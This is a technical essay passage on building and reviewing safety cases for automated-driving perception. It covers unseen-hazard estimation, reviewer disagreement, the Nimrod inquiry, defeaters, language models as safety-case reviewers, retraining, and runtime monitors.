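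Establishing the unlisted-hazard bound by driving alone takes even longer than testing the whole vehicle that way. If the listed hazards add up to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour and the threshold is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the margin is 5 × 10⁻⁸. By the zero-event rule, the team needs 60 million hours without a severe injury from an unlisted hazard, compared with 20 million for the whole vehicle. The margin is always smaller than the threshold, so the bound requires more driving unless the team can count events that are more frequent than injuries.

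One candidate is the number of new hazards that turn up. The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before:

P(next observation is a new type) ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

The fraction above is the chance that an observation removed at random has a type that doesn't appear among the rest, which happens only when that type occurred once. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the estimator to cases where only some items are of interest. This suits driving logs, in which most hours contain no hazard. The numerator then counts only hazard types, while the denominator still counts every observation.

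Suppose a test fleet drives 10,000 hours, and analysts find five hazard types that each occurred in only one of those hours. The estimated chance of meeting a new type in the next hour is 5/10,000, or one every 2,000 hours. This estimate includes hazards that don't cause injury. For the unlisted hazards to fit within a margin of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at most one new hazard in 10,000 could lead to a severe injury. The team can't measure that proportion for hazards it has never met. If it assumes the worst, that every new hazard causes a severe injury, it needs 20 million hours of driving with at most one hazard type seen only once.

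The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's average squared error can be as high as about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 10,000 hours, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.008, about 16 times the estimate. This is the worst case over all possible mixtures of types. The error is much smaller if a few common types account for nearly all observations, but the team is still trying to find out whether they do.

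The result also depends on what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from types never seen to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and test it on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records, not on driving. In one set of 1,533 five-second recordings, defining a type by the wearer's activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in rarely seen types grew each time, although the recordings were the same. With still finer definitions, about 95% of the data belonged to types seen fewer than five times.

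Pal and colleagues calculated these shares from observed frequencies, so a type that never occurred has a probability of zero. The 95% therefore covers types seen one to four times and doesn't test the Good-Turing estimate of unseen ones. It does show how much the result depends on how types are defined. If "construction closure" is a single type, a fleet will soon encounter it many times, and it will add nothing to the estimate. If analysts distinguish closures by layout, lighting and signs, most will be types seen once. A team can get almost any estimate by choosing its types, so it should define them before looking at the data and explain why a vehicle that handles one example of a type will handle the others.

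Even a well-estimated hazard rate may be hard to reduce. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that if the events that trigger failures have a heavy tail, finding enough of them may cost more than anyone can afford. For example, 10,000 unlisted kinds of event, each causing 10⁻¹¹ severe injuries per hour, would together cause 10⁻⁷ per hour, two thirds of BMW's rate for human drivers. In 20 million hours of driving, the fleet would have about two such injuries. If engineers eliminated both causes, the total rate would fall by only 0.02%.

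### How likely is it that the true rate exceeds the threshold?

A margin is a single number, so it doesn't show whether it is based on a hundred frames or a million. A team can instead state the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold. The Bayesian formulas in BMW's framework already contain what the team needs to calculate this probability.

For a function that runs continuously, Werling and colleagues again start from a flat distribution. After n failures in T hours, the rate follows a gamma distribution with shape n + 1 and rate parameter T. (The paper prints the rate parameter as 1, which doesn't fit its own estimate of (n + 1)/T.) Writing x for the threshold multiplied by T, the probability that the true rate is above the threshold is:

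P(rate > threshold) = e⁻ˣ × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!)

For BMW's lane estimation, with no failures in 2,000 hours, the estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the threshold for this function were 10⁻³ per hour, the estimate would be half the threshold. At the threshold rate, 2 failures would be expected in 2,000 hours, so the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold would be e⁻², or 14%. A single failure in those hours would raise that probability to 41%.

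When several uncertain rates enter the calculation, a computer can draw a value for each from its distribution, calculate the total, and repeat this many times. The share of totals above the threshold estimates the probability that the true rate exceeds it. For the two-out-of-three vote in the blocked lane, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter is more than 99%, even if the channels are independent. For ISCaP's stopped car, given three misses in 67 crowded frames, the probability that crowded scenes contribute more than the published figure is about 5% if misses are independent.

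A team can update such probabilities as evidence comes in. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) mentions a framework by Edward Schwalb that uses them to bound the residual risk step by step and to measure whether each change improved the system.

Unlisted hazards also need a probability distribution, because leaving them out amounts to being certain that their rate is zero. The team has little data to build this distribution from, so it has to write down a belief about how bad these hazards could be.

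The probability of exceeding the threshold also doesn't show how far the rate might exceed it. For ISCaP's stopped car, a 1% chance that missed cars stay missed makes the expected rate about eight times the computed one. If the computed rate were half the threshold, the probability of exceeding the threshold would be only 1%, but the expected rate would be about four times the threshold. A team that reports this probability should also report the expected rate.

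## Where is human expert judgement needed, and how reliable is it?

Salvi and colleagues require a human safety expert to review the margin after the calculation. If the expert rejects it, they would resume training the rule-based monitor rather than the car detector. More data may reveal further conditions in which the detector is unreliable, which the team can then exclude from the ODD, but the detector would still miss as many cars as before. In their test during simulated operation, the monitor caught none of about a dozen hazardous misses, so an expert who sees a poor margin has good reason to ask for a better detector instead.

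The expert needs more than the margin, because the stopped-car calculation produces the same crash rate, and so the same margin, whether or not misses are really independent. Most of the judgement has to come earlier, when engineers decide what goes into the calculation.

### What a reviewer can check before the margin

Experts have to judge whether the hazard list is complete. No number of uneventful hours can prove that it is, because a later crash may fit no listed pattern. Statistical estimates of unseen hazards also rely on judgement, because they depend on how analysts define a type of hazard. A reviewer can check which methods the team used to find hazards, who took part, and whether the list covers incidents that other fleets have reported. It also helps to know what the team left out. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examine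 a safety case for a radioactive waste store in which a panel of experts chose the scenarios. They recommend recording some of the suggestions that the panel rejected, with its reasons. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, describe validity and reliability as problems for hazard analysis in several industries, including the car industry.

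Experts must judge which sequences of detector errors are dangerous. In the stopped-car case, a crash takes at least 14 misses. A reviewer can confirm this by checking the tracker's settings and repeating the braking calculation, and one test-track crash after 13 misses would refute it. Salvi and colleagues assume that they have covered every hazardous misperception in this scenario. But both case studies count only missed cars, not cars that the detector places too far away. A simulation will reveal the danger of these distance errors only if somebody thought to include them.

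An algorithm can help define the perception conditions, as it did for Salvi and colleagues, but it sorted the images by eight properties that people had selected, such as weather and brightness. None of the eight describes the car ahead, so the algorithm could not have discovered, for example, whether black cars are harder to detect. A reviewer can look for something else that the misses in one group of images have in common. If cars of one colour have a much higher miss rate, they need their own perception condition. Statistics can confirm such a difference only if someone has thought to record the colour.

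To check whether misses are independent, a reviewer can ask for recordings of whole approaches and see how long the misses last. If misses were independent, they would produce a dangerous sequence in about one approach in 87,000 at the published upper bound for uncrowded scenes. The chance of seeing at least one in 300 recorded approaches would then be about 0.3%, so a single example would be strong evidence against independence. Finding none would show much less, because the sample is so small. Until the team has recorded tens of thousands of approaches, an expert has to judge from the physics of the sensor and the behaviour of the network whether long runs of misses are plausible.

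**The test data.** A reviewer can easily compare the places, times and weather in the test set with those in the ODD. For example, the summer recordings behind the stopped-car result cannot support a claim about winter evenings. But a statistical test can compare datasets only on recorded properties, and deciding whether those are the properties that matter again takes judgement. Even if the test set matches the ODD, the reviewer should withdraw approval if the detector does clearly worse than its bound on a fresh sample from the intended area.

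No measurement can show that a threshold is right. ISO 26262, as Loba and colleagues quote it, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A reviewer can check that the threshold has the right unit and severity, that it refers to a suitable group of human drivers, and that the team fixed it before seeing the hazard rate. New accident statistics could change the figure for human drivers, but they can't settle whether a system twice as safe as those drivers is safe enough.

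### Who reviews the case?

The company that develops the system prepares and reviews the safety case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes this division of work and a four-step review procedure by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, which the GSN standard has adopted. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check the notation and whether the argument is expressed fully enough to assess, in that order, and finally criticise it and try to defeat it.

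The last step is the most valuable, but reviewers can easily run out of time before they reach it. A safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Most reviewers also know less about the system than its developers do. According to Yu and colleagues, the effort of finding the argument in such long documents may lead reviewers to concentrate on presentation instead of content.

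The standards and approval rules differ in how far they separate the reviewer from the developer:

- For its most demanding safety class, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product. That person can still work for the same company.
- UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also calls for independent assessment. Loba and colleagues note that it gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but no process for constructing one.
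- Under the EU and UN approval rules, the decision belongs to a government authority. It can rely on a technical service, which is a testing organisation that the authority has designated.

An internal safety board has the best access to test data and engineers, but it answers to the same management that wants to release the product. An authority can refuse approval, but it depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to show it. Having both makes sense, provided the outside reviewers can ask for raw results as well as the finished argument.

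The public usually sees much less. Many manufacturers publish safety reports, but Loba and colleagues find that these often only imply an argument. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has gone further and published the structure of its argument in a form close to GSN. That version is meant for outsiders and includes no evidence for its claims. An outsider can therefore check whether Aurora has left out a topic, but not whether a detector's error rate is as low as a claim requires.

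Loba and colleagues call an argument sound if experts in the field judge that its remaining uncertainty has been reduced far enough. By that definition, an argument's soundness depends on how reliable the experts are.

### How often do reviewers disagree or miss flaws?

In a study by Greenwell and colleagues, two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases and marked faulty reasoning. One case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. In its nine pages of GSN diagrams, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other 18. Of the 29 different fallacies they found, only 4 were on both lists.

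Even this overlap overstates the reviewers' agreement. All 4 fallacies that both reviewers marked were in a category called "using the wrong reasons", where nearly every example repeated the same inference. One reviewer marked it every time, while the other stopped after the first few. In the remaining categories, the reviewers marked 10 and 3 fallacies, with none in common. Inspectors sometimes estimate the total number of flaws, found and unfound, by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the overlap. With no overlap, as in these remaining categories, the estimate has no upper limit.

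The reviewers did better on an argument about the safety of European airspace as a whole. Both noticed that it treated each region separately and left out what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to the next, an omission similar to the missing dusk in the shuttle example. In the waste-store case, one reviewer found three fallacies and later withdrew one, and the other found none.

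Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement between reviewers, and the reviewers weren't experts in air traffic or geology, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The numbers are still a good reason to use more than one reviewer. The study also produced a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. Several are familiar from safety cases for perception, such as unrepresentative samples, samples that are too small, and results stated with false precision.

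A more recent dataset allows a proper calculation of agreement. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analyse how two safety experts rated 171 objections to two safety cases, one for an adaptive cruise control system and one for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts gave 0, 1 or 2 points for how well each objection explained what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

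κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75 objections, or 56%, when judging why the flaws in the cruise control case mattered. Two people rating at random, in the same proportions as these experts, would agree on 57%, so kappa is −0.02. The other five kappa values lie between 0.15 and 0.44.

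The disagreement is less serious than it looks from these figures. On that question each expert gave only one 0, so almost all their disagreement was about whether a reason was generic or specific. Two experts could differ on that and still agree on whether to approve the vehicle. But if experts can't agree on which objections are good, the choice of reviewer may well affect which ones the team has to answer.

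**The Nimrod safety case.** Independent review can also fail completely. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The fire destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's safety case had taken four years to prepare and missed obvious risks.

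According to the summary of the inquiry's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At the handover meetings, BAE gave the misleading impression that the work was complete to the Ministry of Defence's project team and to QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser. The inquiry found that QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

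A reviewer would have found this flaw by opening the list of hazards and counting the unfinished entries. Haddon-Cave says that the project team signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session, and that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base knew it best, but hardly anyone there knew that the safety case existed.

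The inquiry also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. People could make the same assumption about the next software release for a robotaxi fleet that has driven millions of miles safely.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommends calling them "risk cases" and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also warns that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the diagram starts from the conclusion that the system is safe.

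### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, tries to counter this bias by making the search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its support, part of the work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers always question their own arguments but often leave those doubts implicit. When the team writes each doubt into the argument, a reviewer can see which ones it considered and how it answered them.

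*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters by what they attack. For the stopped car, they might be:

- Rebutting (the claim is false): "The vehicle crashed on the test track after 13 misses."
- Undermining (the evidence is unreliable): "The people who labelled the frames overlooked the same cars as the detector."
- Undercutting (the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence): "The miss rate per frame is correct, but misses persist, so it doesn't give the probability of 14 misses."

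*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that in Assurance 2.0, the claim a defeater attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater. One unanswered objection to a miss rate therefore leaves the top claim about crashes unsupported too. The team can resolve the defeater by refuting it with evidence, changing the argument, or openly accepting it as a residual doubt.

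This strict rule is useful in the stopped-car case. The third defeater in the list is still unresolved there, so under Assurance 2.0 the calculated crash rate wouldn't yet support any claim. Accepting that defeater as a residual doubt would be hard to justify, because persistent misses could raise the crash rate several hundredfold.

Some methods measure progress by counting resolved defeaters. A score of 19|20 means that the team has resolved 19 of the 20 defeaters it identified. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A case that scores 19|20 still has its largest problem if the remaining defeater is the one about persistent misses. A team that searches less thoroughly for defeaters will also have fewer to resolve.

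A search for missing claims and defeaters works only if the people doing it want to find them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, applies Assurance 2.0 to the development of a self-driving system. Its template covers six factors at each stage of development: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This gives engineers a systematic way to look for missing claims and defeaters, but Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the framework's limitations.

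A stronger remedy is the counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion, which both *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) include in the method. For the stopped car, a second team could try to show that the crash rate is far above the published figure. It would look for dark cars that reflect little laser light and for the longest runs of misses in the recordings. Even if the team failed, its attempt would support the original case better than another favourable review would.

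### Can language models draft or review a safety case?

Language models can produce defeaters quickly, and one wrote all 171 objections that the two experts rated. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to rate them automatically. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means it reproduced every reference rating.

This is a way to make assessment more consistent, although they present it as a way to make it more objective. The classifier was trained on objections on which the experts had agreed, and these are probably the easier ones. When experts disagree about an objection, there is no agreed rating to check the classifier against. The ratings also measure how clearly an objection is written and located, not whether it is true.

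Models can also draft the argument. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, describes a model that wrote safety cases for the boarding, communication and control subsystems of an automated vehicle called U-SHIFT. The drafts matched the safety analysis the researchers had supplied well, although the tests were limited. People had already divided the vehicle into subsystems and analysed its hazards, so the model mainly had to turn their conclusions into a structured argument.

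Reviewing assurance cases is harder. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four cases, including one for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts the paths of other road users. The models produced 960 reviews based on Kelly's four steps. All the models rated the cases as moderately good on average, but they agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15).

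Every model sometimes missed claims that had no support, even where the diagram marked them as unfinished. In a safety case for an infusion pump, two different goals had the same label, G3, and Gemini reported both as unsupported although one had plenty of support. Models also referred to elements that weren't in the argument.

The four language models were most useful for checking notation. On a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful), DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, scored 1.55 on that step when it had step-by-step instructions. It scored 2.7 for criticising the argument, which matters most for safety. One researcher assigned these scores, and the study had no list of the real flaws in each case, so it doesn't give an error rate.

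The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones are far more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes, most of which come from careless reading. A good model should also catch wrong units and misprinted powers of ten, which occur in several of the published calculations for perception. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers but not replace them.

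Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA, are more sceptical in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They surveyed 14 publications on the subject, 8 of which tested how well a model performed. Some tests only asked the model for facts about the notation that are in online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in such tests were small academic ones, far simpler than a real safety case, and they were published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have seen the answers.

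Their other objection applies however good the model is. Checking a model's work is a different task from doing the work, and nobody knows how well safety engineers check it. The hard part of writing a safety case is thinking through the system, and a fluent draft may tempt people to skip that. People were willing to sign off the Nimrod safety case unfinished, even though it was written by other people rather than a model.

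The sceptics are right about drafting, at least until someone has studied how engineers check the drafts. Using a model as an additional reviewer is easier to defend. If it raises a false objection, the team loses some time, and if it misses a real problem, the human reviewers can still find it. This holds only if the company doesn't use the model as a reason to employ fewer human reviewers. No reviewer, human or machine, can learn from the text what nobody has measured, such as how often a detector misses the same car in 14 frames of one approach.

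Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Researchers could plant known flaws in a realistic safety case, such as a missing hazard, test frames that all come from one street, or an unjustified assumption of independence. They could then count how many flaws engineers find with a model, with a checklist, and with neither. They would also have a list of known flaws to check the results against, which Yu and colleagues lacked.

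## What happens to the case when the network or its surroundings change?

Reviewers approve a safety case for one trained network in one set of surroundings, but both soon change. Developers retrain a detector when they find useful new examples or when traffic drifts away from the training data. Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP so that the team can then rerun its old test sets and recompute the higher-level limits from the new error rates.

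### When new error rates are not enough

Suppose retraining cuts the stopped-car detector's miss rate in uncrowded scenes from 5.2% to 4%. On the same 1,479 test frames, the upper bound on the miss rate falls from 6.7% to 5.3%, and the probability of a dangerous sequence, calculated with the binomial formula, falls by a factor of about 15 to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. But the new network may make errors under different conditions. If it misses 2% of cars in every frame, perhaps because of their paint, and misses each of the remaining cars in only 2% of frames, the average miss rate is still 4%. At least 2% of approaches then contain a dangerous sequence, about 26,000 times the calculated probability.

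The team therefore has to repeat the search for perception conditions and the check on how long misses last, as well as the error counts. An easy first step is to list the frames in which only the new detector misses the car and look for what they have in common.

Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. Developers see where one version failed and collect training examples to fix those failures, so the next version improves more on the test set than on the road. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting.

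*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) gives a rule for how many samples are needed to test H versions on one dataset. If developers learn nothing from the results, the number is the same as for testing one version with the permitted error probability divided by H. If they learn anything at all, that number has to be multiplied by H. Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 frames without a miss for one version. For twenty versions, it takes about 600 if the results are kept from the developers and 12,000 if they aren't. The larger figure assumes the worst case, in which a developer is trying to overfit to the hidden data.

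Data can also be reused in less demanding ways. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes rounding the test results to a coarse grid, so that each test reveals less about the data, and correcting for the number of modifications. The procedures it proposes approved substantially more of the beneficial modifications than earlier methods did, while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

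Secrecy conflicts with one of ISCaP's main uses, showing developers which condition contributes most to the risk. A sensible compromise is to keep two test sets. Developers can study the first freely, while the safety case uses only the second, and developers are told only whether the new version passed it.

### How a monitor changes the hazard rate

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside the detector and blocks its output in conditions it does not trust. The car then asks the driver to take over or performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. If the hazard rate without the monitor is r, the rate with it is roughly:

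(1 − c) × r + a × h

Here c is the share of dangerous error sequences that the monitor catches in time, a is the number of alarms per hour, and h is the probability that the car's reaction to an alarm causes harm. Missed errors keep the first term high. False alarms raise the second term and reduce availability, the share of time the system can be used. One alarm an hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury each time, would add 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour, almost seven times BMW's illustrative threshold.

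In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi and colleagues tested their if-then rules as a monitor of this kind. They call the rules "fuzzy" because an image can partly belong to a group. They compared the rules with a neural network, two other standard classifiers and a monitor that raised alarms at random. Safety gain is the share of images with a hazardous miss that the monitor caught, and availability cost is the share of images in which it raised an alarm without a hazardous miss. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the published shares.

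| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Hazardous misses caught | Catches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.032 | 0 of 13 | 0.4 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.769 | 11 of 13 | 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.391 | 5 of 13 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.396 | 3 of 13 | 5 |
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 | 4 |

The shares correspond to whole numbers of images if the team used all 2,626 validation images for three of the monitors and only about 2,290 for the neural network and naive Bayes. This does not explain the total of 10 for the random monitor, because the number of hazardous misses should not depend on the monitor.

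The neural network's alarms may not have improved safety. They caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses but also went off on 77% of the harmless images, and random alarms at that frequency would catch at least 11 about 40% of the time. Driving less does not by itself help meet a threshold set per hour of automated driving, so the alarms have to lower the rate of hazardous misses among the images the car still uses. About 519 images remained after the alarms, and 2 of them (0.39%) contained a hazardous miss, compared with 0.57% before, but two events are too few to establish an improvement.

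Salvi and colleagues judge their own monitor much more favourably, calling it an effective means of fault tolerance that can enhance safety by reducing residual hazards without compromising availability. But a monitor that catches nothing does not reduce the residual hazard. They attribute the low gain to the limited potential for improvement, since they had already excluded the worst conditions from the ODD. That explains why the gain could not exceed about 0.005, but it does not explain why the gain was zero. They also write that naive Bayes had the highest gain, although in their table the neural network's gain is more than twice as large.

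The fuzzy monitor did slightly better at predicting errors of any kind. Of its 84 alarms, 46 were on images where the detector had made a mistake, compared with about 35 expected by chance. The experiment included only 13 hazardous misses, so the monitor's true catch rate for them could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper limit). A safety case should set c to zero for this monitor until a larger test supports a higher value.

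Retraining the detector affects the monitor, because the new network may fail in different conditions. The algorithm can update the fuzzy rules one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector erred, checks the prediction and then updates the rules. A person reviews the result once the accuracy is acceptable. Salvi and colleagues allow the training data for the rules to include the detector's test images, but a team that does this needs other images to test the detector and monitor together.

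A reviewer can find mistakes in readable rules that nobody could find by reading the weights of a neural monitor. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for automated valet parking that combines measured light, rain and fog with uncertainty about the network into a running confidence score. It also uses a decision tree, trained on simulated drives, to refine the limits of the ODD. Two of the learned rules place a car travelling at over 57 km/h in heavy rain inside the ODD if visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it if visibility is better. The tree has probably fitted a chance pattern in the simulation runs.

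### Testing the assumptions after release

Werling and colleagues give three reasons to keep watching a system after release. The team may have overlooked a hazard, real conditions may differ from its assumptions, and hazards may become more or less frequent, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their example, a dedicated team analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster on a stretch of road, fixed criteria require the team to shut the system down there immediately. Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot is operating within expected norms, but give no figures.

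Field data can test some assumptions quickly. BMW's example assumes one partly blocked lane every 50 hours. A thousand cars each driving an hour a day should meet 20 a day, and if the true number were 40, the team would notice almost at once. The team would need far longer to notice a doubling of the injury rate, because at BMW's illustrative rate the same fleet would have one severe injury in 18 years.

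However, a car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre only when it recognises that something is wrong, so a detector that misses a stopped car will not trigger one. The team therefore also needs signs of errors that the car did not notice at the time. One candidate is a stopped car that the tracker first reports less than 34.7 m ahead, the distance at which the vehicle in the ISCaP case study should already be braking. Some of these cars will have been reported late because they were hidden behind others, but the fleet can collect the cases automatically and people can then separate those from possible detector errors.

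A measurement like this can serve as a safety performance indicator, the UL 4600 standard's term for a measured quantity whose limit is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has crashed. For the stopped car, other indicators could be the distance between stopped cars (500 m in the case study) and the share of crowded scenes (no more than 4.3%). If a fifth of scenes were crowded, the probability of a dangerous sequence would rise from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. The team could calculate this without testing the detector again.

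*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) makes such checks an explicit part of its argument. It takes its threshold from the quantitative risk norm, which Gyllenhammar helped to write. The car estimates how likely each type of accident is and limits its driving to stay within the norm, for example by allowing for an animal that suddenly runs into the road. These estimates depend on an exposure model, which predicts how often such events occur, and an interaction model, which predicts how other road users behave. If the exposure model underestimates how often animals run into the road, every car in the fleet will drive too fast.

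In one branch of their argument, they therefore claim that both models are valid within the ODD. Three goals support this claim: the models must match the current ODD, the team must continuously use fleet data to confirm or reject them, and the team must re-evaluate them whenever the ODD changes. Gyllenhammar and colleagues add that a team can update an exposure model without redoing the argument for perception, provided the interfaces between the modules stay valid. This works when familiar things become more or less common, but not when something new appears, such as an unfamiliar type of delivery vehicle, because the detector's error rates may change as well.

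The argument is a plan and contains no evidence yet. The open research questions that Gyllenhammar and colleagues list include how continuous data collection affects safety and how to estimate reliably what the perception system can do.

Regulators now expect this kind of follow-up. According to UN News (2026), the new UN rules require audited safety management throughout the system's life cycle, as well as continuous monitoring and reporting of its performance on the road. The draft that Sidley analysed closely links the reporting duties to the safety case.

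### When there is no detector to measure

Everything so far assumes a separate perception component, but an end-to-end driving system uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking. ISCaP starts from a function that gives the single correct answer for every frame, such as where the cars are. Driving has no such function, because many paths past a parked van are safe. Without a single correct answer, misperceptions can't be counted, and the lowest level of the argument depends on that count.

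Some end-to-end networks also output recognised objects or written explanations of their plans. A team could measure these outputs, but a network can report a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that doesn't account for the pedestrian. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) examines where verifiable reasoning can enter an end-to-end planner, and proposes a fact check that would let a team verify the influence of that reasoning for a safety argument.

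Published safety cases for such systems do not calculate a hazard rate. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action system that drives from camera images, takes instructions in ordinary language and comments on what it is doing. Instructions create a hazard that the earlier examples don't have, since a passenger may tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

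Yu and colleagues begin with a conventional hazard analysis and extend it to "safe events", the results of following a harmless instruction. They then provide two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Both split the claim by common situations, drawn from a list of nine that includes intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, in the context of the CARLA driving simulator.

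The patterns address a gap, and the pair of claims captures the same trade-off as a monitor's misses and false alarms. But "is able to reject dangerous instructions" has no number, so it is unclear how many failures would refute it. The claim could be made numerical. Suppose passengers give one dangerous instruction per 1,000 hours, every one that the car obeys causes a severe injury, and the limit for this hazard is 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour. The car may then obey at most one dangerous instruction in 100,000, and showing this takes 300,000 test instructions without a failure. A simulator could run that many, but it is harder to show that they represent what passengers will say.

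Chen and colleagues apply their template to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end system. The template has 15 stages of development and operation with ten subcases each, at least 150 in all. In the published excerpts, the evidence consists of documents such as reviewed requirements, test managers' résumés and procedures for handling incidents. Before an update, the team assesses its impact, repeats the relevant tests and revises the safety case. These documents and procedures help support a claim that the developers did everything reasonably practicable. They can't support a limit on how often the car crashes, because a well-qualified team that follows every procedure may still build a car that crashes too often.

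The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same gap across the field, where most public evidence consists of benchmark results rather than safety certificates that could support deployment.

**Measuring behaviour by scenario.** A team can keep the upper half of ISCaP and replace misperceptions with hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake for a stopped car. Exposure, perception conditions and the adding of rates work as before. The drawback is the amount of testing. If the team allots stopped cars a tenth of BMW's illustrative threshold, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, and assumes that every failure injures someone, then at 80 approaches an hour the zero-event rule requires 16 billion approaches without a failure. That takes 200 million hours of ordinary driving, the same as testing by driving alone. Staging a scenario saves road time only if the scenario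 is rare on the road. Recording how late the car brakes, as BMW does with its sensor channels, would provide more information than counting failures.

Retraining an end-to-end network also means redoing more of the safety case. Most of an ISCaP argument still holds after the detector is replaced, but a new end-to-end network may keep shorter gaps or choose different lanes, which changes the exposure figures as well as the failure rates.

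**Adding an independent checker.** *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets an end-to-end network drive but checks every path it plans. It predicts three seconds of motion for the car and everything around it, and checks for overlaps. If it finds too many in its recent checks, a simple rule-based driver takes over until the network's plans have been safe for a while. On 220 simulated routes, Argus cut collisions per kilometre by an average of 51% for three research models.

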